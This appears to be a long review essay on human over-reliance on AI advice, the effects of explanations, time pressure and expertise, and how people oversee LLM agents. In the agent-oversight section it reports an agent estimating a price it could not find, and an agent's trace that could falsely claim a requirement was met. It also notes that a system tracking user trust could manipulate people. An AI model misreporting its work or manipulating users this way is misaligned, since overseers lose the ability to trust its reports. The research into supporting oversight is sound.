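A person who works with an AI can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people choose among these options by weighing the effort each takes against what they gain from being right. An explanation should then reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. If an AI answers a question about a passage of text and its explanation takes as long to read as the passage, the explanation makes checking no easier, and many people will accept the answer unchecked.

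They tested this account with 731 people and a simulated AI that solved mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI picked the right one 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's choice. Others also saw its path highlighted on the maze, and whenever the choice was wrong, the path went through a wall. People who saw the path could check the choice by looking for a place where the path crossed a wall, while the others could check it only by solving the maze.

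The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), where people's answers were also more accurate. It made no clear difference in the small (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25) mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted no difference in the small mazes, which people could easily solve alone, but had expected the path to help in the medium ones.

People who read the same path in words ("left, up, right" and so on) over-relied more than people who saw it highlighted, and about as much as people who saw no path. The written path contains the same information as the highlighted one, but readers have to keep track of their place in the text and in the maze at the same time.

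In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it broke through a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. Few real systems could offer such a cue, because software that can spot the AI's mistake could usually withhold the answer instead.

The best evidence that people weigh effort against benefit comes from varying their pay. On the largest mazes, 114 people earned one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They over-relied on the AI less in the 50-cent half.

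Vasconcelos and colleagues also let 76 people give up some of their pay to get an explanation. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. These amounts are rough because the published rule for adjusting offers sometimes raises an offer the person has just accepted.

### Why a list of weighted features is hard to check

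Fok and Weld hold that explanations help only by letting people verify answers. They compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. The AI finds the solution, and the person only has to check it.

Most explanations that researchers have tested instead list the features that influenced the AI and how much weight each one had. Suppose a lender's AI gives an applicant 4 points for a steady income, takes away 3 for the size of the loan and 6 for a missing credit history, and recommends rejection because the total is −5. A loan officer can confirm that the points add up, but the list does not show whether 6 points is the right penalty for a missing history. To check the recommendation, the officer still has to assess from scratch whether the applicant would repay.

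A list of features can expose an obvious fault. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think such cases are uncommon, because an AI can easily be wrong for a plausible reason. It can also be right for a bad reason, and then a person who spots the flaw may reject a correct answer.

They support their view with 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that in 24 of these, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. People with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone in only three of the 24, and in those three they also did so when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the other five results, where people could verify the answer, people with the AI outperformed both every time.

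The split is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known. For example, they count written reasons as verifiable for trivia questions but not for logic problems, and another reader might have sorted some cases differently. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring how well an LLM's justification helps people judge whether its answer is correct. If researchers measured this before running a reliance experiment, the argument would be less open to the charge of circularity.

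Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the AI reached its answer. A valid path out of a maze proves that there is a way out, however the AI found it. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) puts more weight on faithfulness, because an unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence and hide the ways in which a model fails. The two positions are compatible, because faithfulness matters more when people cannot check the answer itself and have only the reasoning to go on.

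### A maze that could separate the two accounts

The accounts overlap a good deal. Fok and Weld cite the maze experiments as support and accept that an explanation can help just by making verification easier. The accounts differ when an explanation saves some work without showing whether the answer is correct, or when it would show this but checking it is not worth the effort.

Fok and Weld describe a version of the maze task, which they did not test, that could cover both cases. The person has to say which of three exits is nearest, and the AI recommends one and draws a path to it. They predict this path will not help, because it may be valid without being the shortest. Paths to all three exits would help, because the person could compare their lengths.

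Researchers could decide between the accounts by showing people no path, one path or all three, and paying either one cent or 50 cents for a correct answer. If paths help only when they let people verify the answer, one path should not help at either rate, and three should help at both. If people weigh effort against benefit, one path should help somewhat at 50 cents, because it saves part of the work, and three should help little at one cent. The experiment would also test the worry that a path mainly makes the advice more persuasive. If it does, people who see one path should accept more wrong answers than people who see none.

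### Visual puzzles and legal reasoning

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that LLM explanations helped with one task but not another. In the first, people chose which of eight panels completed the pattern in a grid of shapes. In the second, they worked on logic problems from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. The participants were university students, who were paid for each correct answer.

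Twenty-seven people first answered the puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but hardly changed their confidence. The explanation then raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of five without improving their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

In another puzzle experiment, with 20 people in each group, the AI was right on six puzzles out of ten. People who read an LLM's explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, while people who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 37.5%. The differences between the groups narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.055), and the groups with AI help did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. To correct an answer, a person had to reject it and find the right one, so these figures understate how often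 people rejected wrong answers.

The LSAT experiment also had 20 people in each group and an AI that was right on six problems out of ten.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
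| Answer and an LLM's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the people who read LLM explanations did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. Accuracy was 24 percentage points higher with the explanations than with the AI's answer alone. About 16 of those points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. The evidence is firmer for accuracy than for correcting mistakes, because Cohen and colleagues report identical test results for both, and one is probably a copying error.

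Both accounts can explain why the tasks differed. A reader can compare an explanation with a written argument line by line, but with a visual puzzle has to match words to shapes, as with the written path through the maze. This cannot fully account for the difference, because the experts' explanations of the LSAT problems were also in words and helped much less. The AI explanations also came from different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT problems, so the LSAT explanations may have been better.

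### Judging praise and checking facts

An explanation cannot prove an answer that is partly a matter of judgement. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Each person judged 20 responses in each of five conditions: without AI, with a yes-or-no label from GPT-4, and with the label plus written reasons, highlighted phrases or both. The label was wrong for four of the 20.

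These four cases were hard even without AI, when people got 53% of them wrong. The error rate rose to 71% with the label, 72% with highlights, 77% with written reasons and 78% with both. Written reasons significantly increased over-reliance (*p* = 0.004), but highlights did not (*p* = 0.48). Written reasons also reduced under-reliance, and neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy. People spent about six seconds on a response with only the label and 11 or 12 seconds with an explanation.

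The result slightly favours the verifiability account over the effort-weighing account. People with written reasons spent more time and still accepted more wrong labels, which makes sense if the reasons gave them nothing to check the label against. But the evidence is weak, because they may have spent the extra time reading rather than checking.

Evidence from outside the AI gives people more basis for judging its answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large earlier experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers from an LLM. People over-relied less when the answer cited sources or when a wrong explanation contradicted itself.

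In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty and two evidence documents that people could open with one click on the same screen. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no explanation. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and for each claim people chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

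| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were not significant, but people used the evidence differently. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two. Explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading without making decisions measurably worse. People who trusted the AI more also reported using its explanations more and the evidence less, though these correlations were small.

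Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence kept the explanations from causing over-reliance. That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot confirm it. Rejecting a verdict was also easy, since people only had to ask for more research, not find the right answer themselves.

Other work is less encouraging about showing people evidence. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that connects the claims in an LLM's answer to supporting evidence. The interface lowered the 26 participants' trust in the LLM but did not significantly change their reliance on it. *VArify* (2026), on checking LLM answers in food science, cites a study in which even knowledge-graph experts trusted wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking graphics.

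### The illusion of explanatory depth

People may accept an AI's advice after reading an explanation because they feel they now understand how the AI works. Psychologists call this kind of overestimate of one's own understanding the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts Rozenblit and Keil's finding that people believe they know how a bicycle or a zip works until they have to explain it in detail, and then their confidence falls sharply. Similarly, Chromik and colleagues found that people who had read explanations of an AI system felt they understood it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

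*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) suggests that this illusion explains what happened when 306 people judged loan applications. Each person made ten decisions, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore explanations, such as which features mattered most and what change would reverse the decision. Depending on their group, they used a dashboard, a scripted chat, a scripted chat that referred to their own criteria, or a free conversation with an LLM agent.

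| | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted chat about own criteria | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| LLM agent | 48% | 11% | 63% |

All four ways of exploring explanations made people much more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. The LLM agent increased this significantly more than the dashboard did. Accuracy did not differ significantly, because people also accepted more of the AI's right answers.

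The dashboard and the scripted chats raised people's ratings of how understandable and predictable the AI was, but not their ratings of its reliability or their general trust in it. The LLM agent did not significantly raise any of these measures.

People who talked to the LLM agent also understood the AI less well than people who used the dashboard or either scripted chat. He and colleagues measured this by asking participants to name the three features that mattered most to each decision and comparing their choices with the AI's own ranking. Yet the LLM agent's users spent the longest on the study, an average of 62 minutes, compared with 34 for the dashboard and 22 for advice alone.

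This is consistent with the illusion of explanatory depth but does not establish it. Psychologists expose the illusion by asking people to explain something and then rate their understanding again, but He and colleagues did not do this for the AI's decisions. The fluent text may instead have been more persuasive. A direct test would be to have people predict the AI's decisions on new applications, then check whether those who most overestimated their understanding also accepted the most wrong advice.

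*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) suggests pairing each explanation with another that covers what the first leaves out. This might stop people from inferring too much from a single explanation, but it would also give them more to read.

### Reasons against the recommendation

Explanations have reduced over-reliance most clearly where people could quickly find the error, as in the largest mazes and probably in RoboLeader's messages. Where people had to judge creditworthiness or the quality of praise, explanations mostly made them accept more recommendations, right and wrong alike. Both accounts predict this pattern, so it does not favor either, but it is evidence against the view that explanations always just persuade.

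For tasks where no explanation can settle the answer, an interface could also give reasons to doubt it. In the experiment where people had no way to check an LLM's answers, dual explanations, which argue both for and against an answer, were the only format that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. This is some evidence against a strict version of Fok and Weld's view, although comparing two arguments could count as a weak form of verification.

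Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave people reasons for or against a simulated AI's answer, depending on how much they trusted the AI. Members of the public answered 30 science questions each, and doctors diagnosed 30 patients each from descriptions of their symptoms. For each problem, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final decision, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

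Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high and 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore showed reasons for the AI's answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8.

Showing supporting reasons when trust was low reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%, and showing opposing reasons when trust was high reduced it by up to 36%. These figures cover only cases where trust was very low or very high and the person and the AI had initially disagreed. The effect across all disagreements was generally smaller. The measure of inappropriate reliance adds the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, so it gives both equal weight however often the AI is right.

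Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well. Always showing supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate, and always showing opposing reasons sometimes left people with high trust worse off than showing no explanation. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see explanations come across many misleading ones and stop trusting them, or stop reading them closely.

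The method also worked with a real model, Llama 3.1, in an experiment with 60 people. Over-reliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and under-reliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%.

Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. Participants who saw supporting reasons had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, and in a separate test, a 10-second pause without any explanation reduced over-reliance when trust was high. The comparisons are also not fully randomised, because the explanations could change people's trust and so change which decisions counted as low or high trust in each group.

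Outside the laboratory, an interface would usually have to estimate how much its user trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of right and wrong answers, and none reliably identified when trust was low or high. These methods also depended on telling people the correct answer after every problem, which rarely happens in real work. Srinivasan and Thomason also warn that a system able to track trust could manipulate people, since the reasons that persuade a sceptical doctor when the AI is right could also persuade them when it is wrong.

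## How reliability, time pressure and expertise change which display is better

The experiments that favour status displays and those that favour guidance tested people under very different conditions. The icing aid was wrong three times in ten, while the bands on the drone displays were almost never wrong. The time people had to decide ranged from seconds to minutes, and the participants ranged from professionals to people who had learned the task that morning. Any of these differences could change which display is better. The effect of reliability is the easiest to work out on paper.

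### The break-even accuracy

Suppose a designer has tested an explanatory display and an advisory display on the same task. When the agent is right, people with the advisory display make more correct decisions, by *G* percentage points. When the agent is wrong, they make fewer, by *L* points. If the agent is right in a share *a* of cases, switching from explanation to advice changes people's accuracy by

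*a* × *G* − (1 − *a*) × *L*.

This is positive, so advice is better, when

*a* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | Correct with the explanatory display | Correct with the advisory display | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent right** | 80% | 90% | *G* = 10 points |
| **Agent wrong** | 60% | 40% | *L* = 20 points |

The break-even accuracy is 20 / (10 + 20), or 67%. If the agent is right 80% of the time, people make 76% of decisions correctly with the explanatory display and 80% with the advisory one. If it is right 60% of the time, the figures are 72% and 70%. The 76% threshold in the house-price experiment comes from the same calculation.

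This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the losses in the cases where the agent is wrong count five times as much, *L* becomes 100 and the break-even accuracy rises to 100 / 110, or 91%. The agent that is right 80% of the time then no longer justifies advice. The designers of a shopping assistant and a cockpit can therefore agree on every result of an experiment and still choose different displays, because mistakes do more harm in a cockpit.

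The formula leaves out time. Advice that saves a minute per decision may be worth having even if its accuracy is below break-even. The formula also leaves out learning, and Gajos and Mamykina found that people learned when they had to reach the decision themselves. Finally, it treats *G* and *L* as fixed, although people adapt to the agent they work with.

### Getting used to a reliable agent

People who work with an agent that is nearly always right may stop checking it, which would raise *L*. In the invented example, people with the explanatory display get 60% of decisions right when the agent is wrong, so advice can lower their accuracy in those cases by at most 60 points. If *G* stays at 10, the break-even accuracy can't go above 60 / 70, or 86%. Advice from an agent that is right 95% of the time would still be worth having, even if people caught none of its mistakes.

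That changes if mistakes are serious. If losses count five times as much, the break-even accuracy for people who catch no mistakes is 300 / 310, or 97%, so an agent that is right 95% of the time is not accurate enough. Complacency is therefore most likely to change which display is better when the work is dangerous.

Some evidence suggests that people are less complacent once they have seen an aid fail. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier studies with their life-support simulator, in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. People who had never seen the aid fail, for instance in training, were more inclined to accept its diagnoses unchecked. In Manzey and colleagues' own second experiment, a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did. People rarely see a very reliable agent fail, but trainers can stage failures.

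So *L* depends on training as well as on the display. An experiment in which the agent errs every few minutes will probably underestimate how often people follow a good agent's rare mistakes.

### Eighteen experiments pooled

Human-factors researchers use the term "lumberjack effect" for the idea that more automation helps more when it works and hurts more when it fails, just as taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended their meta-analysis in a reply to critics, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

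Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used rankings. For each experiment, it ranked the aids by how much they automated and by how well people performed with them, counting two aids as tied on performance if the difference was not significant. Kendall's tau, a statistic that compares the two rankings, is +1 if they match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

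| | Average tau, all experiments with data | Average tau, experiments that crossed from information to action |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| Performance after the automation failed | −0.34 | −0.90 |

Sixteen experiments had data on routine performance and nine on failure. More automation was also associated with slightly poorer situation awareness, though this was only just significant.

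The tradeoff looks much steeper in the right-hand column, which covers six experiments that compared an aid for understanding the situation with one that helped to choose or carry out an action. The meta-analysis concluded that people become most vulnerable when automation takes over some of the choice of action, which would strongly support leaving that choice to the person.

But the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. "Failure" here meant that the aid stopped working and people had to do the task alone, not that it gave wrong advice. The figure also appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, both by Manzey's team. In one of them, the life-support experiment, people had trouble taking over after using an aid that did the repair itself, but not after using one that only recommended actions. The result is therefore better evidence against letting the system act than against letting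 it advise.

Rankings also don't give the size of *G* or *L*, because an aid that raises accuracy by one point gets the same rank as one that raises it by 30 if both differences are significant. The meta-analysis is evidence of a tradeoff, but a designer can't use it to find the break-even accuracy.

A later experiment found part of the predicted drawback. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students direct simulated air traffic. For half the students, an aid coloured every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, including pairs that would pass safely, and the student decided which to separate. For the other half, the system itself moved one of the aircraft. Both systems missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

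Students whose system acted for them took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed than students who were shown coloured pairs, but they resolved about as many. The students with coloured pairs raised more false alarms. This is again a comparison of information with action, so it provides little evidence about advice.

In a similar simulation with 192 people, the automation failed only once, and the result was less favourable to showing information. People missed the conflict 42 percentage points more often when the highlighting failed than when the system that acted by itself failed, apparently because they had come to rely on the colours to tell them where to look. Correct highlighting did help people check the acting system. When only that system failed, people who also had highlighting noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had the acting system alone.

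### What people see first when time is short

People in a hurry have less time to check an agent's output, so they will probably accept more of it. Two experiments on this point appear to contradict each other.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, together with an AI's prediction. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to decide. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction, so that a participant who had learned the task had good reason to disagree.

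More time made people less likely to accept wrong advice. They rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25 seconds.

But it helped only where people could recognise the mistake. In the other 28 cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, whatever the time limit. The AI's overall accuracy implies that it was wrong in seven of those cases. Even if every disagreement had been about one of those seven, people would have accepted about 60% of the AI's genuine mistakes.

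Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people followed an AI's suggestion more often when they had more time to make their final decision. Participants first answered on their own, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. The effect of the time they had before their first answer depended on the task.

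As Mastrianni and colleagues point out, both results fit the idea that people anchor on whichever answer comes first. Moving away from that answer takes effort, and people in a hurry give up sooner. On this account, hurrying people who see the AI's advice first should make them accept it more often, which raises *L*, while hurrying people who decide first should make them keep their own answer and ignore more good advice.

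Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, varied both the order and the time pressure. They gave 316 people 20 minutes to solve logic puzzles about which medicine to prescribe to sick aliens. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. Following every AI recommendation would have scored 0.70 on average, and each recommendation came with a reason that was easy to check. Half of the participants saw a clock for the session and another that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle.

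| | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No clocks** | | | |
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Decide first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| **With clocks** | | | |
| No AI | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Decide first | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

(Over-reliance here includes accepting an inferior medicine.)

When people saw the advice first, time pressure raised over-reliance from 41% to 59% (*p* = 0.008), as Rastogi and colleagues' result would suggest. When people decided first, over-reliance rose slightly but not significantly, whereas the anchoring account predicts that it should fall. People had limited time for both the first answer and the revision, so they may have been less confident in a rushed first answer. The experiment therefore supports the anchoring account when advice comes first, but doesn't settle whether the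 account holds when people decide first.

It also shows that the choice can depend on the value of time. With the clocks on, people who saw advice first relied on it too much, but they scored almost as well as people who decided first and took 14 seconds less per puzzle. Dividing average score by average time gives about 1.08 points a minute for seeing advice first and 0.83 for deciding first. Without the clocks, both came to about 0.6. The faster method might do more good overall in an emergency room with a queue of patients, but for a single irreversible decision, the time saved would not justify a slightly lower score.

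In an earlier version with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the clocks on and off every five minutes. People who had worked under pressure kept working fast after the clocks disappeared. In workplaces with occasional rushes, people may therefore hurry their checking at quiet times too.

One way to use limited time is to give more of it to cases where the agent is most likely to be wrong. Rastogi and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, giving people 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. When people were told why the time varied, they rejected more of the AI's low-confidence mistakes. Overall performance was roughly the same as with other ways of dividing the time.

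All three teams tested advice given at different moments or speeds, and none had a group that saw only an explanatory display. The trauma-care experiment included a display without recommendations, but every clinician worked under time pressure. Nobody has yet shown how time pressure changes the difference between the effects of explanatory and advisory displays.

### Professionals, novices and people who think they know

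Expertise affects both sides of the break-even formula, so knowing that users are experts is not enough to choose a display. Experts have less to gain from good advice because they already make most decisions correctly, but they may be better at spotting bad advice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an expert gains 5 points when advice is right and loses 10 when it is wrong. The break-even accuracy is 67%, as in the first example, but the choice of display matters half as much.

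Most of the evidence comes from students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested anyone else. Of those four, only the icing experiment found that routine performance improved with more automation. Two found no relationship, and one found that performance got worse. The average tau for the four is about 0.05, compared with 0.51 for the whole set.

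Four experiments are too few to show that the lumberjack effect disappears among professionals, particularly as two of them gave military personnel tasks partly or wholly outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore ran their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed nuclear operators carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator, with varying amounts of automation. When more was automated, their awareness of the situation rose, contrary to the prediction, and they handled failures no worse.

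Wickens and colleagues replied that the wrong thing had failed, since a valve in the simulated plant stuck while the automated procedure system kept working. This is a serious objection, because the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself fails, and a working aid could well help with a stuck valve. They also objected that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important rather than what the readings were, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

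Jamieson and Skraaning's result is still a reason not to assume that results from students carry over to control rooms. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for real workplaces.

The question is also open for people with less training than the students in these experiments, who were trained in one narrow task. In *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) note that generative AI gives finished work on almost any subject to people with no training in using it. They argue that nobody knows whether the lumberjack effect is weaker, stronger or different for these users.

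People's beliefs about their own expertise may matter as much as the expertise itself. Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, had 529 people play a game in which three diners each order a cheap hotdog or an expensive lobster and split the bill equally. If the other two order hotdogs, a player gets 24 points for lobster and 20 for a hotdog. If both order lobster, the player gets about 13 for lobster and 9 for a hotdog. Lobster always earns more points in the current round, but the other two diners, played by the computer, tended to copy the player's last order.

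The best long-term choice depended on how readily the other diners retaliated or forgave, which changed between games. An assistant called the Dining Guru estimated those tendencies and, whenever the player moved the mouse over it, recommended a dish. The researchers varied whether it explained its advice, how much it did automatically and how many errors it made. Players could see all the information it used. They needed the help, making the best choice in only 59% of rounds on average.

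Players who said they were familiar with similar games reported more trust in the assistant but followed its advice less. A designer who used trust ratings to judge reliance would again have been misled. Explanations persuaded only the players who reported very little familiarity.

Schaffer and colleagues also found that explanations led to automation bias among people who reported more familiarity. This seems odd if the explanations did not persuade those people to follow the advice. The two findings may be compatible because the researchers connect automation bias with people paying less attention as a system gathers more of the information for them. Confident players may have read the explanations instead of studying the game, then made their own choice anyway.

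The researchers measured actual expertise separately and treated claimed familiarity as a sign of confidence. An interface that hides explanations from users who say they are very experienced would therefore adjust to their confidence, not necessarily to their skill.

People's behavior may be a better guide to who will over-rely on an AI than their questionnaire answers. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who over-relied in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half, while personality questionnaires did not significantly predict over-reliance. Under time pressure, the half of participants who over-relied more scored about 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the AI's advice first and 70% when they had to decide before seeing it. The others did about as well either way and were faster with the advice first. This suggests making only the over-reliers decide first, and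 only on hard cases. But Swaroop and colleagues arrived at this idea by exploring data they had already collected, and did not test it on new people. An interface used at work would also need some cases with known answers to tell over-reliance from sensible agreement.

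## What people need to see when they oversee agents that act

In most of those experiments, people made the decision themselves, with an aid that could help or mislead them. An LLM agent that books a repair or edits a company's files makes most of the decisions on its own, and its user reviews them, sometimes beforehand and often long afterwards. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a critique published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh point out that the user hands over discretion as well as labour. For example, a user who asks an agent for the price of aquarium passes also leaves it to choose a website, guess whether the user's family lives locally and decide when to stop searching.

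An agent's trace serves as an explanatory display, and an approval prompt works as advice to accept one action. A person can accept with a click, but after refusing they often have to work out what should happen instead.

### The existing trace and three redesigns

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser and writes code. Its trace lists the planned steps, describes each action in text, summarises groups of actions and stores screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

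In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Adding a pizza to an online cart went wrong in one of nine completed attempts. Listing all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site went wrong in five of ten, and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes went wrong in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, and many looked only at the final answer unless something in it seemed odd.

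For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes, with arrows for their order.
- The citation summary was a short text that justified the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The specification was a checklist of what a correct answer had to satisfy, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests.

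Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They could always open the full trace as well.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The flowchart made the process most prominent, and people caught the fewest errors with it. An agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price in one of them, which a diagram of the steps will not show.

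The comparison is weak, though. Each design came with its own three questions, so the flowchart may have had the harder ones. The percentages correspond to nine errors caught out of 23 with the flowchart and 15 out of 23 with the specification, which is not a significant difference even if every judgement is treated as independent (*p* = 0.14 by Fisher's exact test). People also took longest with the specification and opened the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations, so some of the specification's success may have come from confused readers going back to the evidence.

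### A faster interface that caught no more errors

The final interface linked the specification to the trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking the requirement took the person to the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the existing trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could also search the web, and had about five minutes per answer.

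Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

*g* = correction × (average with new interface − average with existing trace) / standard deviation.

People who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the existing trace. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives an effect size of −0.67, or −0.65 after a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

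| | Existing trace | New interface | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds taken, when people caught an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence out of 7, when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer right answers, not from catching more errors. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. They wrongly rejected two right answers with the existing trace and none with the new interface.

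The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people became surer that a wrong answer was right. The ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly stated in its trace that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick, as though someone had checked the work.

These results all rest on only 11 missed errors with each display. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and the interval for speed includes it. The study gives designers a reason to measure false confidence, but not a reliable estimate of how much false confidence an interface like this one adds.

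Participants liked seeing the agent's assumptions, and they also wanted to know what it had looked for and failed to find. One complained that citations lead readers down the same path the agent took. Someone who follows a citation can check whether the source supports the answer, but won't learn about a better source that the agent never opened.

### Taking part in the plan

People might catch more mistakes if they joined in earlier. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent that ran on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The agent wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight, and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

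Three of the six plans had faults. Among people who could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each faulty plan to produce the right outcome. Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust match the plans' quality any better. The plans looked right because they were tidy and covered most of what the task asked for.

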